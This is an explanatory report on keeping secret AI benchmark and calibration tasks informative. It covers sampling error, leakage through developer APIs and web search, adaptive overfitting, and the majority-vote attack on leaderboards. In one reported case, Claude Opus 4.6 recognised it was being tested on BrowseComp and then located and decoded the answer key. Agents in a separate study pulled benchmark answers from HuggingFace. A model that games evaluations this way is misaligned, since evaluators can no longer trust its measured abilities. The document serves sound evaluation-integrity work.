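# Keeping AI calibration tasks secret under repeated use

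## What is a secret calibration task set, and how can use make it uninformative?

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that measures what an AI model can do, usually by giving it a collection of tasks, usually called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. Evaluators can get wrong results for ordinary reasons, such as a grading script marking correct answers as wrong, a time limit cutting the model off, or the company hosting the model serving a degraded copy of it.

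A calibration task set is a tool for catching such mistakes. It is a fixed set of tasks on which somebody has already established how certain models score. The established score is the reference value, and the frozen model that earned it is the reference model. An evaluator runs the reference model on the tasks and compares the result with the reference value. If the two are far apart, the fault lies in the evaluator's procedure, because the model has not changed. (In machine learning "calibration" also means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That is a different subject.)

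A rough version of this check is already standard advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators compare a small trial run with the scores that developers or others have published, and investigate any large discrepancy. But anybody can prepare for public tasks, so the keeper of a calibration set may prefer to hide them. A secret set is only useful as a check if someone uses it, yet every use reveals something about it to somebody. The keeper therefore needs to know how many times the set can be used before its results become misleading.

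### Two hundred tasks and a model that passes 40%

Suppose a keeper holds 200 tasks that a model either passes or fails. Over many runs under a written procedure, a frozen reference model has passed an average of 80 tasks, or 40%. An evaluator now runs the same model on the same tasks. How close to 40% should the result be?

The 200 tasks stand for something larger, namely all the tasks of the same kind that the keeper might have picked instead. Statisticians call this the population. If a model passes a share p of the population, its score on a random draw of n tasks will typically miss p by about one standard error:

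√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 200, this is √(0.24/200), or about 0.035. The score is therefore typically off by 3.5 percentage points, or seven tasks, and about 95% of draws give a score between 33% and 47%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does the same calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and gets 4 percentage points for a model that passes half of them.

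A standard error of 3.5 points is too large for the evaluator in the example, who is repeating the keeper's own 200 tasks. The formula covers two sources of chance variation: which tasks the keeper drew, and how the model answered on that run (language models often give different answers to the same question). Wang notes that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions needs to count only the second. If the reference model always passes the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 120, every correctly conducted run gives exactly 40%. If it always passes 40, never passes 80 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 80, the standard error of a repeat run is about 2.2 points. The standard error reaches its maximum of 3.5 points only if the model has the same 40% chance of passing every task.

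*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" across the wider population of similar questions. Checking an evaluator concerns the fixed list, while inferring a new model's ability from its score concerns the wider population, where repeated use causes most of its problems.

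An evaluator who reports 43% has given no cause for alarm. One who reports 28% is more than three standard errors off, even at the ceiling, and should go looking for a bug. (All this assumes that the keeper averaged enough runs to pin the 40% down. If the reference value came from a single run, it would carry as much noise as the evaluator's own result, and the ceiling for the difference between them would rise to 4.9 points.)

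### What measurement science does

Laboratories have long worked this way. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration in two steps. The first step relates the known values of standards to what the instrument indicates, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn later indications into results. The known values often come from a reference material, which under JCGM's *5.13 reference material* must be sufficiently homogeneous and stable, and of established fitness for its intended use. A certified one, under JCGM's *5.14 certified reference material*, also comes with a document from an authoritative body that gives its value and the uncertainty. The standard example is human serum with a certified cholesterol concentration, which a laboratory runs through its analyser to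 check whether the result matches the certified value.

In the running example, the 200 tasks and the frozen model together correspond to the serum, 40% corresponds to the number on the certificate, and the evaluator's prompts, tools and grading scripts correspond to the analyser.

Some properties have a value only relative to the procedure used to measure them. *ISO 17034 Definitions* (2021), from the accreditation body IAS, gives crude fibre in food and the impact toughness of materials as examples, and allows comparison only between results from the same procedure. A pass rate on AI tasks is clearly another such property. A reference model that scores 40% with one attempt at each task may score 50% with two, and both scores would be correct. The 40% is meaningless without the procedure, so the keeper has to hand over the procedure along with the tasks.

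The JCGM vocabulary also has a rule worth borrowing, that a given reference material can be used for either calibration or quality assurance in a given measurement, but not both. An evaluator who adjusts the grading script until the reference model scores 40% cannot then cite the 40% as proof that the script works.

People have proposed carrying these habits over to AI for some years. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, complained that researchers compare two systems on a dataset without reporting whether the dataset is precise enough to detect the difference between them, an omission no one would accept with a balance or a ruler. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats reference cases as calibration standards and periodic re-evaluation as recalibration. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), the word "benchmark" itself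 comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations.

But the comparison does not hold for secrecy, because a developer who learns something about the 200 tasks can change the next model, whereas nothing a laboratory learns from a vial of serum changes the cholesterol in a patient's blood.

### Who learns what

Four parties come near the set in the course of a test.

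| | Tasks | Answers | Reference values | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | All | All | All | All that come back |
| Evaluator | Yes, when running the tests itself | Only if it also does the grading | Only if the keeper discloses them | Those of its own runs |
| Developer of the tested model | Any that pass through its servers | Not directly, but it can solve the tasks | Only if someone publishes them | Whatever the keeper or evaluator releases |
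| Tested model | Yes, during the run | Only by accident, such as a solution file left in the test environment | No | No |

The keeper has some freedom over the evaluator's row. For example, it can withhold the 40% until the evaluator has committed to a number, so the evaluator isn't tempted to tinker until the numbers agree.

The evaluator has much less control over what the developer keeps. Most evaluators reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that sends each request to the developer's servers, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that the developer then receives the test prompts in plain text. The evaluator has to rely on a contract and on trust to prevent the developer from keeping them. The tested model is the least worrying of the four because a frozen model retains nothing after the run, but its successor might retain the tasks if records of the run end up in training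 data.

### Three ways to stop being informative

**Content leakage** means that tasks or answers reach people or training data that should not have them. Suppose that 50 of the 200 tasks, with answers, end up in the training data of a new model whose true pass rate is 40%. The model now passes those 50 and 40% of the other 150, which makes 110 tasks, or 55%, although its ability on the population of tasks has not changed. The routine check on the evaluator would not reveal the leak, because the reference model was frozen before it happened and still scores 40%. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a well-known case from public tasks in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but such a complete split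 is hard to attribute to luck.

**Adaptive overfitting** is a gain on a test set that comes from reacting to earlier scores and does not carry over to fresh tasks. It can happen even if no tasks leak. The classic protection against overfitting is a holdout, which is data that developers keep out of their work and use only to test the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators use one too, by adjusting prompts and settings on one part of the tasks and reporting the score on another part that nobody looked at while adjusting. This works the first time the holdout is used, but after that the developer's choices begin to depend on its scores.

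Suppose a developer never sees the tasks in a 200-task set but can submit models and see their scores. It submits 20 variants, each of which would pass 40% of the task population. If each variant always gives the same answer to the same task, and the variants succeed and fail independently of one another, the best of the 20 will score around 46% by luck alone. If the developer keeps that variant and runs it again on the same 200 tasks, it scores 46% again, so the improvement looks real, but on 200 fresh tasks it should score about 40%. Real variants of one model resemble each other, which shrinks the effect, but a developer who uses each score to design the next submission can make it much larger.

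Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the underlying mistake with a cartoon in which jelly beans are tested for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will eventually pass the usual threshold of statistical significance. With repeated scoring, each new hypothesis can also build on the last answer. The model and the test set are then no longer independent, and the ordinary error formulas, including the one above, no longer apply directly. Allouah and Duchi (2026) state in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this happens even when the test set is hidden and no example has leaked. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* describes how the rules of the competition site Kaggle address this problem. Participants check their progress against one holdout as often as the contest allows, and a separate test set, used only once, decides the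 final ranking.

**Saturation** is the loss of a task set's ability to distinguish the best models, and it can happen even if nobody adapts to the tasks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found it in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are bunched together well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnant, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Suppose one new model passes 97% of the 200 tasks and another passes 99%. The set cannot rank them, because the difference would have to exceed about 2.7 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, treating the two results as independent.

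Saturation also hurts calibration by making some grading errors harder to notice. A faulty grading script that passes one in five failed tasks would raise the score of a 40% reference model to 52%, and the evaluator would notice. The same script would add only 0.4 points to the score of a 98% model, and no one would notice. The old 40% model can still expose that script, but it cannot confirm that the evaluator properly handles much stronger models, which may work for longer or use tools that the old one never touched.

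If the tasks were kept perfectly secret and only scores were released, their content could not leak. But the developer with 20 variants would do exactly as well as before, because it only ever used the scores, and models would still improve and crowd towards 100%. The keeper could end adaptive overfitting by withholding the scores too, but then nobody would learn anything from the test.

### How much to disclose, and why the tasks stay fixed

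Few benchmarks are simply public or private. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts them into fully public sets, sets with public questions and hidden answers, private sets open to researchers, closed proprietary sets, and others, including sets that are continually renewed. Each arrangement involves a trade-off. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) acknowledges that open benchmarks are easy to reproduce and reuse, but a popular one encourages heavy tuning of prompts and settings, and copies of it spread across the web.

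Truong and colleagues draw what seems the most useful distinction, between a benchmark's content (questions, answer keys, scoring rules) and its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). Stanford's HELM publishes both. SEAL, from the data company Scale AI, uses undisclosed datasets and describes its tasks only in broad categories. The owner of the SAT, the American college admission test, keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and validation studies. Truong and colleagues favour the SAT's arrangement for AI, but warn that every API call transmits the full text of the question, whereas a human candidate remembers little of an exam.

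The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a sequestered testing programme, is towards the private end of the range. Its first phase covers three subjects, one of them a set of 10,000 trials on human genome variants. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, outside organisations supply the data, others supply the models, and NIST hosts the tests as a neutral party. NIST also posts the results of every submitted system, which still provides the feedback that adaptive overfitting needs. Separately, NIST's *FAQs* caution that results on these tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new ones.

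Some private benchmarks generate new tasks for every test, which can work well for ranking models. This has serious drawbacks for calibration, because a reference value belongs to particular tasks. With 200 new tasks each time, random variation in which tasks are drawn brings the standard error back to the full 3.5 points. To match the 2.2 points of the mixed case above, the keeper would need about 480 new tasks per check, and would have to know the reference model's pass rate in the whole population of tasks rather than on one list. The keeper would also have to be sure that each new batch was no harder than the last, or a result of 34% could mean either a broken grader or a difficult batch.

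Keeping the same 200 tasks avoids all this, but anything people learn about the tasks stays useful. A task that leaked in the first year is still in the set in the third, and a variant that scored well in March because these 200 tasks happened to suit it will have the same advantage in June.

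## How do tasks leak when a model is tested through its developer's API?

Suppose task 117 of the keeper's 200 asks a model to repair a broken spreadsheet program. The evaluator's software, usually called a harness, adds instructions to the task and sends it in plain text to the developer's servers, which return the model's reply. Copies of the task can then remain in half a dozen places, most of them outside the evaluator's control.

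### Where the copies stay

Tasks leak most obviously into the developer's request logs, which companies keep to trace faults, bill customers and look for abuse. A task that the model works on in steps can leave many copies there, because model APIs typically keep no memory between requests and the harness resends the whole conversation each time. A 50-step task reaches the developer 50 times, and a run of 200 such tasks sends 10,000 copies.

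Developers automatically scan requests for misuse, and a person may read the ones that are flagged. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help page for business customers, nobody at the company can read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and Anthropic may keep flagged text past the normal deletion date. A task that tests whether a model can break into a computer will probably be flagged, while a spreadsheet task is unlikely to be. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when tested in June 2026. The filter that refuses a prompt may not be the one that alerts a reviewer, but both presumably look for similar subjects. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to read the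 tasks that a keeper has most reason to hide.

An evaluator may also reach the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers models from several developers. Amazon then handles the tasks too. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that data sent to earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed within Amazon's systems, but that the only permitted setting for Fable 5 shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic. The terms changed between June and the autumn, and Anthropic now states that data retained through Bedrock stays with Amazon.

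If the model uses tools, more parties can see the task. When it searches the web, the search engine receives the query, which may contain much of the task. When it runs code on a hosted service, that service receives the files. According to its *Official Testing Policy*, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, leaves web search off because a search could leak hidden tasks.

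The evaluator also keeps its own copies of the transcripts, which it needs to settle disputed grades, and these may end up on shared drives, rented computers and staff laptops. ARC Prize reviews outside teams' code before running it on hidden tasks, to check that it does not log sensitive data or call unknown services. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check a result, but a transcript normally contains the task, and web crawlers can then collect it for training data. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page for one model, shows which public tasks the model solved but gives only overall scores for the hidden ones.

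### From a stored copy to a higher score

A logged task can raise a later model's score only if someone adds it to training data or otherwise builds on it, correct answers are available, the new model learns them, and an evaluator tests that model on the same task.

The developer often receives the tasks without the answers, because the evaluator keeps the answer key. If a model passes 40% of 200 tasks, the developer's log holds 80 correct solutions and 120 wrong ones, but doesn't show which are which. A successor trained on all 200 would learn the mistakes along with the solutions and might still score about 40%. If the developer's staff solved 50 of the failed tasks and the successor learned those solutions too, it would score 65%. Solving the failed tasks used to take patient experts, but now a stronger model can often do it. Some programming tasks also come with automatic tests, and if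 the harness sends those along, the developer can train a model against them until it passes.

A developer can also raise its model's score without copying the tasks. An employee who reads the 200 tasks and notices that a third of them concern spreadsheets might order a thousand practice spreadsheets to train the next model. That model would be better at spreadsheets, but its score would overstate how much it had improved at everything else.

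A leak from any one test is fairly unlikely to do harm, but a calibration set goes through many tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 1% chance of putting the tasks in somebody's training data. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18% after 20 runs and reaches 50% after 69. Runs with the same developer are not really independent, because the same contract and data systems govern all of them, so a keeper probably adds more risk by testing a new developer's model than by retesting a model from a developer already used.

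Popular test sets are used to test models from many developers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026, all with a score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles. Some of those models have public weights, so they can be tested without using the developer's own servers. But if the developer offers no API, ARC Prize uses another public provider, which then receives the tasks instead.

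### What researchers sent to ChatGPT

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) made an early count of this kind of exposure for public benchmarks. They reviewed 255 papers whose authors had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and recorded which test data the researchers had sent, how much, and by which route. The route mattered because OpenAI could by default train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but from March 2023 it did not train on API data unless customers agreed. Balloccu and colleagues concluded that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after release.

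The figure measures only OpenAI's opportunity to train on the examples, not whether it did, and many of them were already on the web. Evaluators can also easily avoid the website, and a professional today would normally use an API under business terms that exclude training. But exposure has grown in other ways. Agents send a task many times, stronger models make an unanswered question more valuable to whoever holds it, and developers have a new reason to store what customers send.

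### Zero data retention and Claude Fable 5

A provider that promises not to train on the tasks can still store them, and a thief or a careless employee could then access them. Cautious evaluators therefore ask for zero data retention, a contractual promise that the provider will not store prompts and outputs after processing them. ARC Prize requires this of every provider whose models it tests. Even so, it calls the tasks it uses for commercial models its "Semi-Private" set, because they pass through outside APIs and some may leak over time. Its prize competition uses a separate set that only a few trusted parties can access. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, describes this set as theoretically free from leakage.

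On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with stronger and weaker safeguards. It also began storing all business customers' prompts to these models, and the replies, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention on older models. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic said it would not train on the stored data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that ARC Prize nevertheless declined to run its hidden tasks on Fable 5, and said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their proprietary prompts.

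Anthropic had a serious reason for the rule, which is that some attacks are invisible in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and a monitor that keeps nothing cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and extortion campaigns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, so a trusted account is no proof of a harmless user. For a model that can help with serious cyberattacks, this is a strong case for looking across requests. (Awkwardly, an evaluator who runs the same 200 tasks over and over with small changes to the prompt may look rather like an attacker.)

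ARC Prize's refusal still looks reasonable. Thirty days is short for one test, but if a keeper tests at least once a month, Anthropic will always have a copy in storage. The keeper cannot verify the deletion, and Anthropic exempts flagged text and anything it must keep by law. Declining delayed the publication of one model's scores, whereas a leak could have spoiled the set for every later model. However, the Semi-Private tasks had already passed through other companies' APIs under promises just as hard to verify, so the added risk was probably modest.

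*If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) notes that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged. Nobody could test the model in between. On 24 July, ARC Prize published a score of 90.4% on the Semi-Private ARC-AGI-2 tasks for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that the rule did not cover. Business customers had meanwhile objected to the rule for their own reasons. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, predicting that Anthropic would change course once it saw the effect on its revenue.

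On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The company also offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. The news site The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by 23 November.

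These terms may not fit an evaluator. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, still gives at least 30 days of storage as the default, including for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The temporary exemption is for a customer's internal business applications, and it is unclear whether a benchmark run for publication counts as one. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption.

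ARC Prize did eventually get its scores. It lists 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 for Fable 5, 90.0% for Fable 5.1 and 93.8% for Fable 5.2, as well as 97.72% for Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version. The Fable 5 entry is dated 9 June, which is presumably the release date, since ARC Prize declined to test the model at launch. The test may have taken place by late July, when The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* credited ARC Prize with a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3. The official list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or 5.1. It also doesn't give the terms on which ARC Prize ran the three models. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero data retention from all providers, so Anthropic probably granted it an exemption.

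Even if everyone honours a zero-retention agreement, it doesn't fully protect the tasks. The developer's servers must still process each task to answer it, and Anthropic still runs real-time safety filters on traffic exempt from retention. The developer's promise also doesn't bind a search engine that receives the model's queries. Anthropic controls retention separately for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, so an evaluator who starts a run in the wrong workspace could leave copies on the servers for 30 days without anyone breaking a contract. An enclave, which is hardware that hides its contents even from the machine's operator, could replace some of these promises with a technical barrier.

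### Leaks through web search

A model with web access can find the answers to its tasks online, and its own searches can put the tasks there.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined the logs of AI agents that searched the web while answering questions from three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark itself, with correct answers, on HuggingFace, a site where researchers post datasets. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. When the researchers blocked HuggingFace, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

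Averaged over a whole benchmark, that comes to less than half a percentage point, which is small compared with the 3.5-point standard error of a 200-task set. But Han and colleagues point out that a one-point change can alter the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking HuggingFace alone may not be enough, since their further experiments suggested that it was not the only source.

This kind of leak requires no training, so it can affect even a frozen reference model. Suppose 20 of the keeper's 200 tasks appear on the web with answers. The reference model would have passed about eight of them anyway. If it can search the web and finds the answers to the other 12, its score rises from 40% to 46%. The keeper would see the score move away from its reference value and might well blame the evaluator's grading script.

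Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes a stranger case. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI encrypted the public copy so that nobody would stumble on the answers. On nine questions, Claude Opus 4.6 found a leaked answer on web pages that had reproduced it. On two others, it searched without success, began to suspect that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and then found and decoded the answer key. Another 16 attempts to do the same failed. The 11 questions make up less than 1% of the benchmark, so the effect on the score was small. But the case shows that encrypting a public answer key no longer reliably stops a capable model from reading it.

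The BrowseComp runs also left traces on the web. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search, even if no product matches, so the agents' queries became pages that later agents could find. A secret set starts with no answer key online, but a model that searches for phrases from task 117 may publish fragments of the task this way, and each new run can add more.

### When the developer has a right to the tasks

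Sometimes the developer already has the tasks because it paid for them. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until around that time that OpenAI had supported the project.

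In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold. One of Epoch AI's leaders said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems.

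There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. With a few hundred problems, that gap is much too large to be chance. But Epoch AI offered innocent explanations, including that OpenAI might have used more computing power per problem or a better harness, and that the two tests used different versions of the problem set.

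An organization that keeps test tasks secret can accept a developer's money without giving the developer the tasks. ARC Prize, for example, accepts donations from AI labs and names its donors, but gives sponsors no privileged access to its hidden tasks.

If a developer owns the tasks the way OpenAI did, little stops it from using a stored copy to raise its models' scores. It may keep the tasks for as long as it likes, it has most of the solutions, and it can test any number of models without asking anyone. A promise not to train on the problems rules out the most direct way of using them, but it does not clearly rule out adaptive overfitting, since the developer could still run many variants of a model on the problems and release the one that scores best.

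## How can scores alone reveal a hidden task set?

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many variants, that variant's score overstates its ability, even if the developer sees no scores until all the runs are finished. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, use coin flips to show how the best of many scores can exceed true accuracy. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so every method of guessing has a true accuracy of 50%. A single method has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 flips right, but if 100 methods try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. In a more realistic example, 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort things such as images into categories) each have a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 3,000 items, the best of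 them should score about 91.7%.

The inflated record also puts later entrants at a disadvantage. Møllersen and Holsbø consider a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, better than all 1,000 others. It has only about a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%.

The effect is larger on a set of 200 tasks. In the earlier example, the best of 20 variants, each with a true pass rate of 40%, scored around 46%. The best of 100 should score about 48.7% and the best of 1,000 about 51.2%, so testing fifty times as many variants less than doubles the error.

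A keeper can allow for this kind of luck with a wider margin of error. If a developer fixes k systems without any information about the n hidden tasks, the chance that any of their scores misses the truth by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 200 tasks and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 9.6 points for one system and 16.3 points for a thousand. (The formula is a cautious one, so even the first margin is wider than the usual 7 points.)

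### When each score shapes the next submission

The formula no longer applies once the developer reads a score before building the next variant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the system submitted in round t as

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_(t−1), R_(t−1))

Here R_1 is the first system's score, R_2 is the second's, and so on, and A is the developer's process for turning past results into a new system. The scores depend on the hidden tasks, so f_t depends on them too.

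An ordinary confidence interval works because a draw of 200 tasks rarely suits a given system unusually well, so the interval isn't guaranteed to hold for a system that somebody has adjusted to suit the tasks already drawn.

Restoring a guarantee requires allowing for every system the developer might have submitted. A 200-task set has 201 possible scores, so there are 201¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible sequences of ten scores, and each might lead to a different eleventh system. Replacing k with that number raises the margin to 38 points, which is too wide to be useful. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reduces the number of possibilities by announcing only clear improvements. The 38-point margin is a worst-case bound, and no known attack does that much damage in ten submissions, but a very simple attack does substantial damage in a hundred.

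### The majority-vote attack

Suppose the 200 hidden tasks are yes/no questions and the developer doesn't know any of the answers. Blum and Hardt's attack needs only random guesses and their scores. A slightly more efficient version works as follows.

1. Submit k sets of random answers, and note each score.
2. Keep every set that scores above 50%. Flip all the answers in every set that scores below 50%, so that 46% right becomes 54% right.
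3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the k sets now give.

A random set gets 100 questions right on average, but typically misses that number by a few in one direction or the other. The average size of the miss is √(n/(2π)), or 5.6 questions. After flipping, every miss is in the developer's favour, so the average set has 105.6 right answers, or 52.8%. In general, each set now has this chance of being right on any one question:

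1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

An edge of 2.8 points is tiny, but voting magnifies it. With k = 100, a question gets about 52.8 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average is therefore 0.56 standard deviations above the 50 votes needed for a tie. The chance that the majority is right is the share of a bell curve that lies below that point, which mathematicians write as Φ(0.56). For any k and n that are not too small, the expected accuracy is

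Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

With 100 random submissions and 200 questions, the vote scores about 71%, while the best single submission scores about 59%. With 1,000 submissions, the vote scores about 96% and the best single submission about 61%. The developer still knows nothing about the subject, and the same system would score about 50% on 200 fresh questions.

Blum and Hardt's original version discards the sets that score below half, which lowers the result after 100 submissions to about 65.5%. They simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The voted answers scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000.

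The developer does not need to see the questions. It can build each variant around a scrambling rule that turns the text of any question into an arbitrary yes or no, and always gives the same answer to the same text. The final system applies all 100 rules and takes the vote. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that attacks of this type, which treat every item separately, work without access to the items. The scores can therefore reveal enough about the answer to task 117 for a system to get it right, without revealing the task's wording.

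Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a rule against tinkering between submissions would help only if it also covered that one. Rounding the scores does not help much either, because the developer mainly needs to know whether each score is above or below 50%. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about 7 percentage points for 200 tasks.

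A pass/fail answer is much safer if nearly every submission fails, because an expected result carries little information. Nakkiran and Błasiok show in *The Generic Holdout* that the number of false hypotheses a researcher can reject with one dataset then grows exponentially with the dataset's size, provided that the researcher stops after confirming a few true ones. But with a pass mark of 50%, about half of random submissions pass, which gives the developer the information the attack needs.

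### How many queries a set can answer

The gain from voting is modest, roughly (1/π)√(k/n) for k submissions and n tasks. A developer therefore needs about π²α²n submissions to produce an error of α. With 200 tasks, that is about five submissions for an error of 5 percentage points and 20 for an error of 10. With 10,000 tasks, an error of 5 points takes about 250 submissions.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) covers the general case. The table shows how many tasks a keeper needs for all k answers to be within α of the truth, ignoring constants and minor factors.

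| Kind of use | Tasks needed | Queries that n tasks can bear, for a fixed α |
|---|---|---|
| Systems fixed in advance, exact scores | log k / α² | Exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive systems, exact scores | k / α² | About n |
| Adaptive systems, scores with suitable random noise | √k / α² | About n² |

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) points out that, in the worst case, exact scores on a reused set have no better guarantee than splitting the set into k pieces, one for each of k queries. With 200 tasks and 100 queries, each piece would contain two tasks.

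*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows how to answer many more queries from the same task set. The keeper adds a random amount to every score, which hides the small differences that an attacker would otherwise collect. With n tasks and k queries, each score is then roughly as accurate as one from n/√k fresh tasks. For 100 queries to a 200-task set, that is about 20 fresh tasks per query, compared with two if the set were split evenly between queries. Thresholdout, a reusable-holdout method, builds on the same idea.

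Adding noise helps a small task set less than "n squared" suggests. With a tolerance of 10 points, the table's formulas give 100 queries without noise and 10,000 with it for a set of 10,000 tasks. For 200 tasks, they give two queries without noise and four with it. The missing constants could change these figures considerably, but the table does not imply that a 200-task set can be used safely 40,000 times.

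### Why no general method does much better

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient procedure can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries on n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which is about as many as adding noise to the answers allows. Both proofs assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as almost all of cryptography does.

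The proofs adapt a technique for tracing pirated films. A distributor can give each customer a copy with its own pattern of hidden marks. If several customers mix their copies to make a pirate version, the distributor can still trace it to at least one of them. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, the keeper plays the role of the pirates and the attacker plays the distributor.

Suppose the keeper has drawn a sample of 200 items from a population of 400,000, and each item contains its own secret key. The attacker, who knows the whole population, assigns a value of +1 or −1 to every item, encrypts each value with that item's key, and asks for the average. The keeper can decrypt only the values for its own 200 items, so it has to base its answers on those. Over many queries, the attacker finds items whose values agree with the answers suspiciously often, and concludes that they are in the sample.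 It removes each identified item from later queries, so the answers begin to reveal the others. Once the attacker knows nearly all 200, it can ask for an average that differs greatly between the sample and the population.

Hardt and Ullman recovered one item at a time, using about n² queries per item, or about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive version of the code that exposes essentially the whole sample in about n² queries.

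The theorems rule out a method that is safe against everyone, but they don't imply that ordinary developers will do this much damage, because no real developer has a list of the entire population with a key to every item. The theorems also assume that the keeper has to answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt avoid that requirement because a leaderboard only has to be right about the best system so far.

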